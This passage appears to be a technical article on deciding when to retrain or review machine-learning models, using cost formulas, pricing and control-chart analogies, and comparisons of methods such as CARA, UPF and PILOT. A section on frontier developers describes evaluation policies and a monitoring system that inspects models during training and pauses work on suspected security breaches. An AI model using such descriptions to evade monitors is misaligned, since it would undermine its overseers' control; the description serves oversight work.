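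A team should also leave some metrics out of the sum. If it can cheaply recalibrate one country's scores without changing the rest of the model, that country's average error should have its own trigger, based on the cost of recalibration. The team should also exclude properties that training sets at random, such as the admission rates that Feng and colleagues measured, because retraining gives them a new random value instead of returning them to target.

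## When to call for human review

Besides retraining or waiting, the fraud team can choose each week to have people measure how far off the model is. Suppose analysts label 10,000 recent payments at 80 cents each. The review costs $8,000, a fifth of the cost of retraining, and measures the deviation with a standard error of 0.4 points, small enough that we can treat the measurement as exact. The review doesn't improve the model itself, so it is worth paying for only if it might change what the team does next.

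### When only looking costs money

Start with a team that has no weekly audits and can correct a deviation for nothing once it knows the size, perhaps by adjusting every score. Write φ for the cost of a review and T for the number of weeks between reviews. The problem is the same as choosing a calendar schedule for retraining, with φ in place of C, so the cost per week is

φ/T + aσ²T/2,

which is lowest when

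T = √(2φ/(aσ²)).

If a review costs φ = $8,000, the fraud team should review the model every 8 weeks. This costs $2,000 a week, half for the reviews and half from the model being off target. The best interval would double if a review cost four times as much, and halve if drift volatility doubled.

Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, derive this square-root formula for a firm that must pay to find out its best price but can change the price at no cost. Such a firm changes its price after every review. Real firms often review a price and leave it unchanged, which suggests that changing it costs something too.

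### When looking and retraining both cost money

In the published version, *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2011), the firm again pays one fixed cost to observe and another to change its price.

The best policy combines a dead band with a flexible review date. If a review finds the deviation outside the band, the firm corrects it and waits T₀ weeks before looking again. If the review finds a deviation d inside the band, the firm leaves the price alone and looks again after approximately

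T₀ − (d/σ)²

weeks. It returns sooner when d is large because the deviation is more likely to cross the edge soon. There is a simple way to read this formula. After T weeks the expected squared deviation is d² + σ²T, so the firm looks again whenever that quantity reaches σ²T₀, whatever the last review found.

For the fraud team, the formulas in the 2010 working paper give a wait of 13 weeks after each retraining and a trigger of 1.75 points. The formulas are accurate only if a review costs at least about 18% as much as an adjustment, and the fraud team's reviews are just above that, at 20%. Solving the model numerically gives the same 13 weeks but a trigger just under two points. If a review finds a deviation of one point, the team should wait about nine weeks before the next review, and if it finds 1.5 points, about six.

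Under this policy, the team reviews the model every 10 or 11 weeks on average and retrains it every 34 weeks. About one review in three leads to a retraining. The total cost is roughly $3,850 a week. The best calendar schedule without reviews costs $4,470 a week, and a team that could always see the true deviation for free would spend $2,580.

The trigger is well below the 2.8 points that suit a team with free monitoring. Such a team can wait when it finds a deviation of 2.5 points, since it will see at once if the deviation reaches 2.8. A team that pays $8,000 for each check would soon have to pay for another, so it does better to retrain now. Even so, the deviation at retraining is typically about 2.9 points, because it often passes the trigger between checks.

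Reviewing the model before retraining is worth the price, even though the team could skip the review. A firm has to look before it can set a new price, but fresh training data will correct a model whatever the deviation is. Thirteen weeks after a release, there is roughly a 70% chance that the deviation is still inside the band. Retraining without a review at that point would waste an average of about $19,000, more than twice the price of a review. If reviews cost about $15,000 each, reviewing first would be no cheaper than retraining every 18 weeks without a review.

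Steady decay weakens the case for reviews, since the team can predict most of the deviation. Alvarez and colleagues find something similar for prices. When inflation is low compared with the cost of a price change, firms change prices only after a review, but when inflation is high enough, they sometimes change them without one.

### What the number of reviews reveals

Reviews may be rare because acting on them is expensive, even if the reviews themselves are not. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a firm may seldom look at its price because changing it costs too much. For the same review cost, the fraud team's first review after a release should come at 8 weeks if retraining is free, 10 weeks if it costs $8,000 and 13 weeks if it costs $40,000. A manager who wants more frequent reviews might get them by making retraining cheaper.

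The ratio of reviews to retrainings is more informative, because in the model it depends almost entirely on their relative cost. If a review costs as much as a retraining, the team should review about 1.7 times per retraining. If a review costs a fifth as much, the team should review about 3.2 times per retraining. A team can compare these figures with its own records to see what relative cost its current practice implies.

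Alvarez and colleagues collected surveys of how firms in Europe and North America set prices. The median firm in the euro area reviewed its price a little under three times a year and changed it about once. In the United States, the medians were 2 reviews and 1.4 changes. Many questionnaires offered only coarse answers, such as "quarterly" or "yearly", so the researchers put more weight on surveys that asked about reviews and changes in the same way. They judge that the true ratio of reviews to changes is between one and two. In their model, a ratio of two means a review costs a little over half as much as a price change.

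### An inner and an outer level

The fraud team's weekly audits also give it a rough, cheap estimate, with a standard error of about one point after filtering, and it can pay for an accurate one. Sadeghian and colleagues describe a comparable choice, in which their software can retrain the model, alert a person or roll back to an earlier model.

The calculation is simplest if the team has one last chance to act. Suppose the fraud model will retire in ten weeks. A deviation of d points left alone for that time costs 10ad², so, as before, a team that knew d would retrain if it was more than two points. The team has only an estimate, m, with standard error r. Drift from now on adds the same cost whatever the team does, so we can leave it out. The expected costs are then

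- 10a(m² + r²) if the team waits;
- C if it retrains;
- φ + E[min(10ad², C)] if it pays for a review and then takes the cheaper action.

A review is better than waiting if

E[max(10ad² − C, 0)] > φ,

that is, if the expected saving from catching drift that the team would otherwise have missed is more than the price of the review. It is better than retraining at once if

E[max(C − 10ad², 0)] > φ,

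where the left side is the expected waste from retraining a model that did not need it.

When m is small, the team probably doesn't need to retrain. When m is large, it will probably have to retrain anyway, so a review would only add to the cost. In between, either decision could be right and a review is worthwhile. With a standard error of one point, the team should wait if the estimate is within 1.4 points of the target, call for a review if it is between 1.4 and 2.3 points away, and retrain without a review if it is further away than that. We call 1.4 points the inner level and 2.3 points the outer level. If reviews weren't available, the team would retrain at 1.7 points.

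These results from the model show how the two levels change with the quality of the estimate and the price of a review:

| Standard error of the estimate (points) | Cost of a review | Inner level (points) | Outer level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $8,000 | no reviews | retrain at 1.9 |
| 1 | $4,000 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | $8,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | $12,000 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | $8,000 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

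The inner level depends most on how noisy the estimate is. With a standard error of half a point, an $8,000 review is never worth its price because the team already knows enough. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the team should call for a review at an estimate of only half a point, because the true deviation could easily be more than two points. If the team had only a single weekly audit, with its standard error of two points, it should pay for a review even when the audit puts the model exactly on target.

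Both levels fall when drift does more harm. If errors did twice as much harm per squared point, the inner level would fall from 1.4 points to 0.5 and the outer level from 2.3 to 1.8. Cheaper retraining also lowers both levels and narrows the gap between them. At $20,000 per retraining, the team should call for a review only between about 0.9 and 1.1 points, because a needless retraining would waste much less money.

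If a model will stay in service, its team has another reason not to call for a human review, because the next few weekly audits will often settle whether to act. Reviews are most useful when waiting would do a lot of harm or when more audits won't help, for example because the auditor is biased.

### When reviewers are scarce

The cost of a review should include the value of the other work the reviewers could have done in that time. Suppose a company runs many models like this one, and its analysts can do only a third of the reviews that the $8,000 rule calls for. If they take requests in order of arrival, a doubtful case might wait behind one where a review is unlikely to change anything.

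A better method is to raise the notional price of a review until requests match the analysts' capacity. If the estimates are spread evenly between 1.4 and 2.3 points, adding $4,000 is enough. The review zone then narrows to between 1.6 and 1.9 points, about a third of its former width.

When reviewers are short of time, some of the models that lose their review should stay in service. Those with estimates between 1.9 and 2.3 points should go straight to retraining, because leaving them alone would be the more expensive mistake.

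### Inspections and control charts

Factories had to decide when to send someone to check a machine long before anyone had to make that decision for AI systems. In *Machine Monitoring Using Probability Thresholds and System Operating Characteristics*, Pollock and Alden study a machine that is either good or bad. An operator sees signals that are only loosely related to the machine's condition, and can stop production to check it. Checking a good machine is a false alarm that wastes time, but waiting too long to check a bad one lets it keep making scrap.

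Their rule is to keep a running probability that the machine is bad and check when it reaches a threshold. If the machine has the same chance h of failing in every period, the odds that it is bad after each new signal are

new odds = L × (old odds + h)/(1 − h),

where L is how many times likelier the signal is from a bad machine than from a good one. When the chance of failure is constant, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same rate of false alarms.

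This approach suits faults in a data feed better than gradual drift. Suppose the feed that supplies each payment's country has a 1% chance of breaking each week, and a slightly odd reading is four times as likely if the feed has broken. The probability of a fault is 4% after one odd reading, 17% after two in a row, and 46% after three. A team with a 30% threshold would send an engineer in the third week. A Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest reading, might never raise an alarm, because no single reading was very unusual.

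If the signals carry no information, the probability of a fault still rises with time, so the rule becomes a schedule of evenly spaced checks. A schedule is therefore the sensible choice for a fault that no dashboard can show.

In economic design, statisticians choose a control chart's limits and sampling interval based on costs. Zempléni, Véber and colleagues (2004), in *Control charts*, use three costs: taking a sample, a false alarm, and each unit of time that a shift goes unnoticed. They model the process as a chain of states, calculate how often it is in each state, and search for the control limit and interval with the lowest total cost.

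The sampling interval follows much the same logic as the fraud team's reviews. Suppose faults arrive at a rate of λ a week, and each costs w a week until somebody finds it. If a check costs c, never misses a fault and is run every T weeks, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 weeks on average. The total cost is then c/T + λwT/2 a week, which is lowest when T is √(2c/(λw)). This is the earlier formula with λw in place of aσ². If faults become four times rarer, the lowest cost halves. Zempléni and colleagues found that it fell by about half in their fuller model, which includes false alarms and shifts of random size.

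They also found that when shifts varied in size, a higher cost for missed shifts hardly changed the best control limit, and that sampling more often was usually the better response. The fraud team's inner level changed much more when errors became more harmful, but in that example the team could check on only one date. A team that can choose when to check should probably respond to greater harm by checking more often as well as lowering its inner level.

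A CUSUM chart, which accumulates small deviations, cost 5% to 25% less than the best chart of single readings when all shifts were the same size. The saving was largest when shifts were rare and false alarms were expensive. Zempléni and colleagues' method was substantially cheaper than the conventional procedure when they applied it to data from a Portuguese pulp and paper plant.

With either approach, it is still hard to estimate what mistakes cost. Pollock and Alden write that the costs are "difficult (if not impossible) to obtain" in many cases. They suggest plotting the time lost to checks against the time spent making scrap for a range of thresholds, and letting a manager choose a point on the curve. A machine-learning team could do the same by plotting analysts' hours against weeks of undetected drift.

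### Credit scoring's two cut-offs

Lenders already have a rule with an inner and an outer level. They sort customers into bins by score, and compare the share in each bin when they built the model, pᵢ, with the share today, qᵢ. The Population Stability Index (PSI) is

PSI = Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

By convention, lenders leave the model alone if the index is below 0.1, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding it above 0.25. Not everyone uses these thresholds. Singh's tests, for example, used a single threshold of 0.2.

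The population stability index (PSI) doesn't account for costs, and lenders apply the same two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.25, to models with very different costs. If scores follow a normal distribution and their average moves by δ standard deviations, PSI is about δ² when there are many bins. A PSI of 0.1 then corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.25 to a shift of half a standard deviation.

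The index grows with the square of the shift, so its cut-offs should scale with costs in the same way as a trigger based on excess loss. If rebuilding cost one-sixteenth as much, a lender that was right to rebuild at 0.25 should instead rebuild at about 0.06.

We can also work backwards from the cut-off to the retraining cost it implies. If drift follows a random walk and harm grows with the square of the shift, then under the fourth-root rule the cut-off is right when one retraining costs as much as the harm from operating at the trigger level for a sixth of the average time between adjustments. If a lender's index takes two years on average to reach 0.25, the lender is acting as though a new model costs as much as 17 weeks of harm at that level. That might be about right for some lenders. If another lender's index reaches 0.25 in six months on average, the same cut-off implies a cost of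 only about four weeks of harm.

Fixed cut-offs also ignore sample size, as Singh's false alarms with small batches showed. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of 0.1 for 90 recent customers and 0.001 for 9,000. The inner level is therefore far too low for a small lender's monthly sample and may be needlessly high for a large lender's.

More fundamentally, PSI measures changes in the mix of scores rather than errors in them. If a lender starts advertising to younger customers, the index may pass 0.25 even though the model's predictions remain accurate. The index may also stay near zero when a recession makes each kind of customer riskier without changing who applies. A high PSI is therefore a better reason to investigate the model than to rebuild it, and a low PSI is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

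### When frontier developers test again

Developers of the most advanced AI models also have to decide when to carefully evaluate whether a model has become capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. An evaluation can take weeks of expert work and, like a review of the fraud model, doesn't repair anything. Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies on when they will test again or report on risk.

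Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set an interval of three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company changed this in October 2024 to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training run. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

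Anthropic said it gave up the three-month interval because it had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that the extra time improved them. These are good reasons for a longer interval, but the company gives no calculation for six months or for a factor of four. Under the square-root formula, doubling the interval would be right if a thorough evaluation cost four times as much as a rushed one. The formula leaves out the benefit Anthropic emphasized, that a slower evaluation may also be more accurate.

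In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to center on published risk reports. The version that took effect in July requires a report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these reports overlap with the system cards that accompany new models but go further in assessing overall risk.

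Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy thus combines scheduled reports with a capability or risk trigger, but the timing rules no longer mention a multiple of compute. Staff decide what counts as significant, which avoids relying on a crude number but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a report is overdue.

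OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) selects systems for testing when they change rather than on fixed dates. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Examples include every frontier model the company plans to release, a major new agent, an existing model opened to customer fine-tuning, and a minor update that proves unexpectedly capable. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

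OpenAI's testing closely resembles the two-level policy. Every covered model first goes through automated evaluations, with scores set in advance that suggest it may have reached a threshold. The advisory group can then conclude that the model has or has not reached the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attackers or a laboratory study. OpenAI says it runs automated evaluations often and deep dives periodically because the pace of releases has increased.

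The cheap tests are more useful for ruling out a problem than for confirming one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out a capability, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

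European rules add scheduled reviews. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under these rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

The fraud team leaves its model unchanged during a review, but OpenAI tightened the safeguards on its Astra model before it knew the result. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached its highest level of concern for cyberattacks, which it calls Critical. It immediately extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and ran more evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

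OpenAI goes further when it monitors models in training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. People see only what those investigators escalate, which saves their time. The whole system still uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the report is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

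The company doesn't explain the choice of 30 minutes, but the limit covers a case the two-level policy leaves out, in which a review produces no answer. When reviewers run out of time, somebody has to act on the evidence available, which for the fraud team means going back to the 1.7-point trigger it would use without reviews. Pausing by default makes sense if a missed breach would do far more harm than an interrupted training run, and some harms may be too severe to weigh against a pause at all.

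## Methods that estimate whether retraining will pay

The dead-band rule requires a cost for each squared point of deviation and an assumption about how the model drifts. Machine-learning researchers have instead mostly used a model's record to estimate how much a new version would save, and compared that saving with the cost of retraining.

In 2015, Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl proposed treating each update as an investment, worth making if the gain in performance exceeds the resources it uses. They calculated this return on past data and suggested monitoring it in service, according to *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023). Deciding in advance is harder because a team spends the resources once, but the gain arrives over weeks or months and depends on how long the new model stays useful.

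### Counting the errors that users meet

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis designed a method called CARA that weights errors by how much they affect users. They give the example of a real estate firm whose customers ask about mansions. If the price of studio apartments changes, a drift detector may flag the model for retraining, although few of the firm's customers would benefit.

CARA therefore weights each error on the latest labelled data by how similar that case is to the queries users are sending. It then does the same for the data the model was trained on and subtracts the result. Without the subtraction, a model would seem to grow stale whenever users asked harder questions, even if a new model couldn't answer them any better. The operator states the cost of retraining in the same units. For example, a team might count five seconds of training as equal to 150 wrong answers.

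A rule that retrains only when the staleness cost of the latest batch exceeds the cost of retraining waits too long, because it counts one period's harm while the benefit of retraining lasts for many periods. Under this rule, the fraud team would wait until a single week's errors cost $40,000, at a deviation of 6.3 points, and would pay 2.7 times as much as with the best trigger. At the best trigger, the harm is only $7,750 a week, about a fifth of the cost of retraining.

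CARA instead searches past data for the threshold that would have given the lowest total cost. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested both rules on six synthetic streams and three real ones, and compared them with the best schedule chosen in hindsight. On all nine streams, the obvious rule retrained less often than the hindsight schedule, as the dead-band model would predict. The obvious rule cost 9% to 193% more than that schedule. CARA's tuned threshold cost 6% to 67% more, and it cost less than the obvious rule on eight of the nine streams.

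Another version of CARA retrains when the staleness accumulated since the last retraining reaches a tuned total. On eight of the nine streams, this cumulative rule cost more than the threshold on current staleness. The gap was widest on a stream whose inputs drift away and return every 15 batches, where the cumulative rule cost 60% more than a schedule chosen in hindsight and the threshold cost 9% more. As in the dead-band model, a running total does badly when drift reverses by itself.

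All these costs are based on CARA's own estimate of staleness, not on the errors users met. The drift detector ADWIN had higher average accuracy than CARA's threshold on all three real streams. The difference was largest on forest-cover data, where ADWIN was right 80% of the time and CARA 66%, though ADWIN retrained 43 times and CARA 17. CARA also needs fresh labels in every batch and a history to tune on (25 batches in these tests).

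### Forecasting the next model's errors

CARA chooses its threshold before the model goes into service and then keeps it. *When to retrain a machine learning model* describes a method called UPF, which makes a new forecast before every decision. It summarizes the costs in one ratio,

α = c/(eN),

where c is the cost of a retraining, e the cost of a wrong prediction and N the number of predictions in each period. The denominator is what a period would cost if every prediction were wrong. Suppose the fraud model made 50,000 decisions a week and each mistake cost $20. A week of nothing but mistakes would cost $1 million, so α would be 0.04. A retraining would then pay for itself if it lowered the error rate by one percentage point for four weeks.

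The total cost, in these units, is α times the number of retrainings plus the sum of the error rates over all periods. To minimize it, a team has to predict the error rates of its current model and of models it has not yet trained.

UPF learns to do this from a few past models. In the main experiments, it had 21 measurements from seven periods of history, each recording how a model trained in one period performed in another. UPF fits a linear regression to these measurements with four predictors: when the model was trained, when it was tested, the time between the two, and how far the average inputs moved between the latest two batches. It refits the regression as new results arrive.

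At one retraining every 31 weeks, the fraud team would need four years to collect seven models. It could instead train models on archived data, which would cost much less than seven releases because nobody would have to approve or deploy the models.

UPF turns each predicted error rate into a probability distribution. It then totals the costs over the remaining periods for retraining now and for keeping the old model, assuming in both cases that later decisions follow the same rule. It retrains if the 95th percentile of total cost is lower for retraining now. The rule has no fixed trigger level, so a given loss of accuracy may justify retraining when many periods remain but not near the end, as with a fraud model that is about to be retired.

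The high percentile is meant to protect against bad forecasts. In a comparison on six datasets, it gave lower costs than the median on five, by 0.3% to 4%, and slightly higher costs on the sixth. Even this small benefit is surprising, because UPF assigns the same variance to every predicted error rate and treats its prediction errors as independent. The two totals are therefore about equally uncertain, and comparing their 95th percentiles should nearly always lead to the same decision as comparing their medians.

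Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because a new model that performs worse than predicted will probably keep doing so in every period until the team replaces it. UPF therefore understates the risk of a bad retraining, which a cautious rule most needs to account for.

The researchers' limit on the number of useful retrainings requires less information than the forecasts. Let L be the most that training one period later can change the error rate. After r retrainings in a horizon of T periods, one more can use data at most T − r periods newer, and its benefit can last at most T − r periods. It can therefore save no more than L(T − r)², in the same units as α. From this the researchers conclude that the best number of retrainings is at most

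T − √(α/L).

This limit can be too low by one. If only one period remains, retraining may be worthwhile whenever α is less than L, but the formula rules it out. Adding one to the right-hand side corrects this. The limit is still useful as a first check, because a team with rough estimates of α and L may find that it needn't consider retraining.

### How well the forecasts worked

The researchers tested UPF on electricity prices, flight delays, two sets of reviews, wildlife photographs and two synthetic streams, with eight decisions in each run. They measured total cost over a range of α, up to the value at which a planner with perfect foresight would never retrain.

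UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on flight delays. UPF's lead over the next-best method was 18% on the photographs, 8% on a synthetic stream with a moving boundary between classes, 5% on electricity prices, and less than half a percent on the other three.

On the electricity data, when the retraining cost was high (α = 0.9), perfect foresight led to no retraining, and UPF retrained once in ten runs. ADWIN, which ignores cost, averaged one retraining per run. When the cost was low (α = 0.1), perfect foresight led to 5.6 retrainings per run, while UPF averaged 2.5, CARA's threshold 0.3 and ADWIN still one. UPF correctly retrained more often at the lower cost, but not often enough.

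Predicting when to retrain is harder than predicting how often. On a dataset of game reviews where performance changed irregularly, UPF retrained about as often as it should have when retraining costs were low, but at the wrong times. Methods that simply retrained more often did better.

The researchers tested wrong values of α only on the same game reviews. The error in α had to be large before it raised the total cost by more than 1%, and overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. This increase isn't directly comparable to the 6% added in the dead band by overestimating the cost of retraining twofold, because UPF's total includes the errors that even a new model makes, while the dead band counts only the harm from being off target. On the game reviews, UPF cost only 0.6% more than perfect foresight over the full range of α, so a 1% increase is large compared with what better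 timing could have saved.

### Learning a trigger from experience

UPF's regression needs little data because it assumes a simple pattern of decline. More flexible methods need more data. In the same researchers' test on electricity prices, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which estimates the long-run value of each action from past outcomes, cost about 70% more than UPF.

Forecasts of time series such as traffic or electricity demand provide much more feedback, because the true values arrive soon afterwards without anyone labelling them. In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, a conference paper due in February 2027, Kwak, Jung and Park (2027) use forecast errors to train a retraining trigger called PILOT. They take a model that has not been retrained and, at each point in its history, subtract its average squared error over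 the previous 48 hours from its average over the next 48. A small neural network learns to predict this difference from recent errors. PILOT retrains the model when the prediction is more than one standard deviation above its running average, if at least 100 hours have passed since the last retraining.

PILOT uses a threshold rule that doesn't account for cost. If the price of a release rose from $100 to $40,000, PILOT would retrain just as often until someone changed the threshold by hand. It also predicts whether the old model will get worse, not whether a new one would be better. If a fraud model had been four points off target for months but was getting no worse, PILOT would be unlikely to retrain it, whereas a dead band would have triggered retraining long before.

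Kwak and colleagues tested PILOT on eight datasets with three kinds of forecasting model, and it had the best average rank for accuracy with all three. They used the number of retrainings only to break ties when counting wins and losses. With the simplest forecasting model, PILOT's error on exchange rates was 0.8% lower than CARA's, but PILOT retrained 23 times and CARA four times. On electricity consumption, UPF was slightly more accurate with three retrainings than PILOT was with about 32. The comparison also puts CARA at a disadvantage, because Kwak and colleagues fixed its threshold at 0.05 instead of tuning it to the data.

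When labels arrive late, a team must make several decisions before it knows how the first one turned out. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* addresses this problem with a contextual bandit, a program that estimates each action's reward from what happened in similar situations. At each step, the bandit either waits or updates the model. The reward is the change in performance, minus a penalty for computing time and a fixed penalty for each update, which corresponds to the fixed intervention cost. The reward also includes a small bonus for waiting when drift is low.

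The program picks the action with the higher total of estimated reward and an allowance for exploring, so it has no trigger level. Like the rule that compares one batch's staleness with the whole cost, it may undervalue an update, because it judges each action by the performance change that follows rather than planning over the life of the new model.

On a stream of flight delays, the bandit updated in only 1.6% of periods and had the highest F1 score of the policies tested, 0.21. F1 combines precision with the share of delayed flights that the model catches. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a rule that predicted a delay for every flight would score about 0.30. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.506, and guessing would give 0.5. With a model this weak, the test provides little evidence about when to update a good one.

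The delayed-label results also suggest that the updates helped little, since late labels should otherwise have lowered the F1 score. Instead, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.22 when labels came ten batches late rather than immediately, with one fewer update on average.

The choice of reward had a much larger effect. Rewarding gains in accuracy instead of F1 raised the average number of updates from 8 to 169. Like the dead band, a learned policy still depends on someone deciding how much each kind of error matters.

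### How a budget sets a price

Many teams never state what a retraining costs, and their managers instead give them a budget, such as two releases a year or a fixed amount of computing time. The implied cost of a retraining under that budget is the harm that one more retraining would prevent.

In the continuous dead-band model, suppose the team may retrain b times a week on average. It has to set its trigger at σ/√b, which leaves an off-target cost of aσ²/(6b) a week. A small increase in the budget lowers this cost by

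aσ²/(6b²)

for each extra retraining. With a budget of one retraining a year, the fraud team's implied price is about $113,000. Another retraining would cost only $40,000, so the budget is too tight. With two a year, the implied price is about $28,000, and the team should leave part of the budget unspent.

The price also rises with the speed of drift. If σ doubled, the same budget of two retrainings a year would imply a price of $113,000. A budget that was ample when drift was slow can therefore become much too small when fraudsters change their methods more often.

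This calculation requires a and σ. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, derive a rule that adjusts the price as it goes along, without knowing either. It keeps a running debt, Q. Each update adds its cost, λ, to the debt, and every period subtracts the allowance, λ̄, though the debt never falls below zero. The rule is to update when

V × (estimated gain) > λQ + ½λ² − λ̄λ,

where V sets how much performance matters relative to the budget. The right-hand side is the current price.

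Suppose an update costs one unit and the allowance is 0.1 units a period, enough for one update every ten periods. With no debt, the price is 0.4. An update raises it to 1.3 in the next period, and it then falls by 0.1 in each period without an update. If the team updates three times in a row, the price reaches 3.1, so a fourth update needs an estimated gain almost eight times as large as the first did. A team with a known cost and a steady rate of drift would do better with a constant price. The debt is a way to find roughly the right price by trial. Unused allowance is not saved, so a quiet year does not leave room for extra updates in the next one.

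The exact gain from an update depends on future data and decisions. The proofs in *RCCDA* assume the gain is known, but in practice the program uses a substitute that combines how far the current loss is above its lowest past value with how much the loss has just risen. This is proportional-plus-derivative control, which is familiar from process engineering.

A poor estimate needn't cause the program to exceed its budget, because a large enough debt will always stop further updates as long as the estimated gain has an upper limit. But it can lead the program to use its budget at the wrong times. If the data become harder, the loss will stay above its old minimum and the program will keep making updates that cannot lower it.

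Piaseczny and colleagues allowed one update in ten periods over runs of 250 periods. Their rule had the highest average accuracy in the eight main tests, which used two image datasets. Its lead was largest when new kinds of images arrived in random spikes. In that case, it reached 73% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 61% for the next-best policy. When the change was gradual, its leads were mostly small compared with the variation between runs.

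Beytur and colleagues find an implied price of training time for sudden drift, where the provider pays for that time rather than for each release. When the best plan is to train at full speed after a change and then stop, the price is the improvement from one more unit of training multiplied by how long the new conditions are expected to last. If a provider stops when another hour of training would reduce harm by $100 a week, and the conditions are expected to last 20 more weeks, it is acting as though an hour of training costs $2,000.

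The stopping rule depends on the time since the change rather than on a measured deviation. To set the stopping time, the provider needs to know its budget, its maximum training speed and how long past conditions lasted. It doesn't need the exact learning curve, which affects only the implied price. The rule assumes that the provider notices each change at once and immediately has data from the new conditions. In simulations, the rule reduced average loss by up to 72% compared with spending the same budget at a constant rate.

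Beytur and colleagues also consider a provider who trains continuously but can send only a few new versions to users, which is closer to the situation of a team whose releases are expensive. Suppose training reduces the excess loss after a sudden change by 22% a week, and the new conditions last a year on average, with the same chance of ending in any week. Their formula implies that a provider with one release should wait 10.6 weeks. With two, it should release after 4.9 and 15.4 weeks, and with three, after 3.1, 8.0 and 18.5 weeks. The gaps grow because the model improves fastest at the start, when users gain most from a quick replacement.

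## Experiments comparing triggers with schedules

In the dead-band model, a trigger on one accurately measured metric costs 42% less than the best calendar schedule. In experiments on machine-learning models, however, schedules have often done better. CARA's tuned threshold, for example, cost more than the best schedule chosen in hindsight on all nine of its test streams.

Dasari's *When to Retrain* directly compares triggers with schedules in 3,933 runs. In each run, a simple linear classifier labelled a stream of cases and received the correct label immediately after each prediction. The data were artificial, network traffic that included intrusions, or LendingClub loans that might default. Halfway through, the relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly, gradually, or back and forth between two states. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and in the main runs a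 new model took effect 11 to 520 cases after the decision to retrain.

One policy spread its retrainings evenly over the run. A second retrained when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed a threshold, which was 27% for the artificial data. The third used the drift detector ADWIN, which compares older errors with newer ones and raises an alarm if their averages differ by more than chance would explain. This was the accuracy after the change on the artificial data, when the model stayed frozen between retrainings:

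| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat the error threshold by 8.6 points under abrupt drift and 9.8 under gradual drift, calculated before rounding. Both triggers did better than the schedule when the changes recurred, but the error threshold's lead was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on the network and loan data. Those results are less certain, because Dasari had only three versions of each stream and added artificial changes to them.

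### Why the triggers lost

The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its budget before the change, when retraining could not help. With the shortest delay, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the change and not at all afterwards. The three budgets also average 11.7, so it must have used its whole budget in practically every run. Its accuracy after an abrupt change was then 49.3%, about the same as never retraining.

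Sampling noise explains much of this. Dasari measured an error rate of 23.8% before the change and set the threshold 3.2 points higher. But an error rate based on 200 cases has a standard error of 3.0 points, so about one window in seven would pass the threshold by chance. After an abrupt change, models that were never retrained averaged a 51% error rate. A threshold of 35% would have easily detected the change, with few false alarms if these models also started near 23.8%. Dasari included 35% in the calibration but favoured the setting that detected the change soonest among those with at most one false alarm.

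The threshold also applied to the raw error, including the part that no retraining can remove, whereas a dead band applies to the deviation from what a new model could achieve. Even with scheduled retraining, the error rate after the change averaged 29% to 30%. Some of those errors came before the first repair, but if newly trained models often had error rates above 27%, the threshold policy would have kept retraining whether or not anything had changed.

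The dead-band model also predicts that a schedule will outperform a trigger that acts on unfiltered readings. In the running example, a team that applies the 2.5-point trigger to single audits spends more on releases alone than the best schedule costs in total. Dasari's result is therefore good evidence against thresholds on raw error, but it doesn't show how a trigger on a filtered estimate would have performed.

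Under abrupt drift, even a perfect trigger could have improved only a little on the schedule, because there was just one change and the schedule's next useful retraining came 500 or 1,000 cases later, depending on the budget. Repairing the model at once would have raised accuracy over the remaining 5,000 cases by roughly three to six points compared with the schedule.

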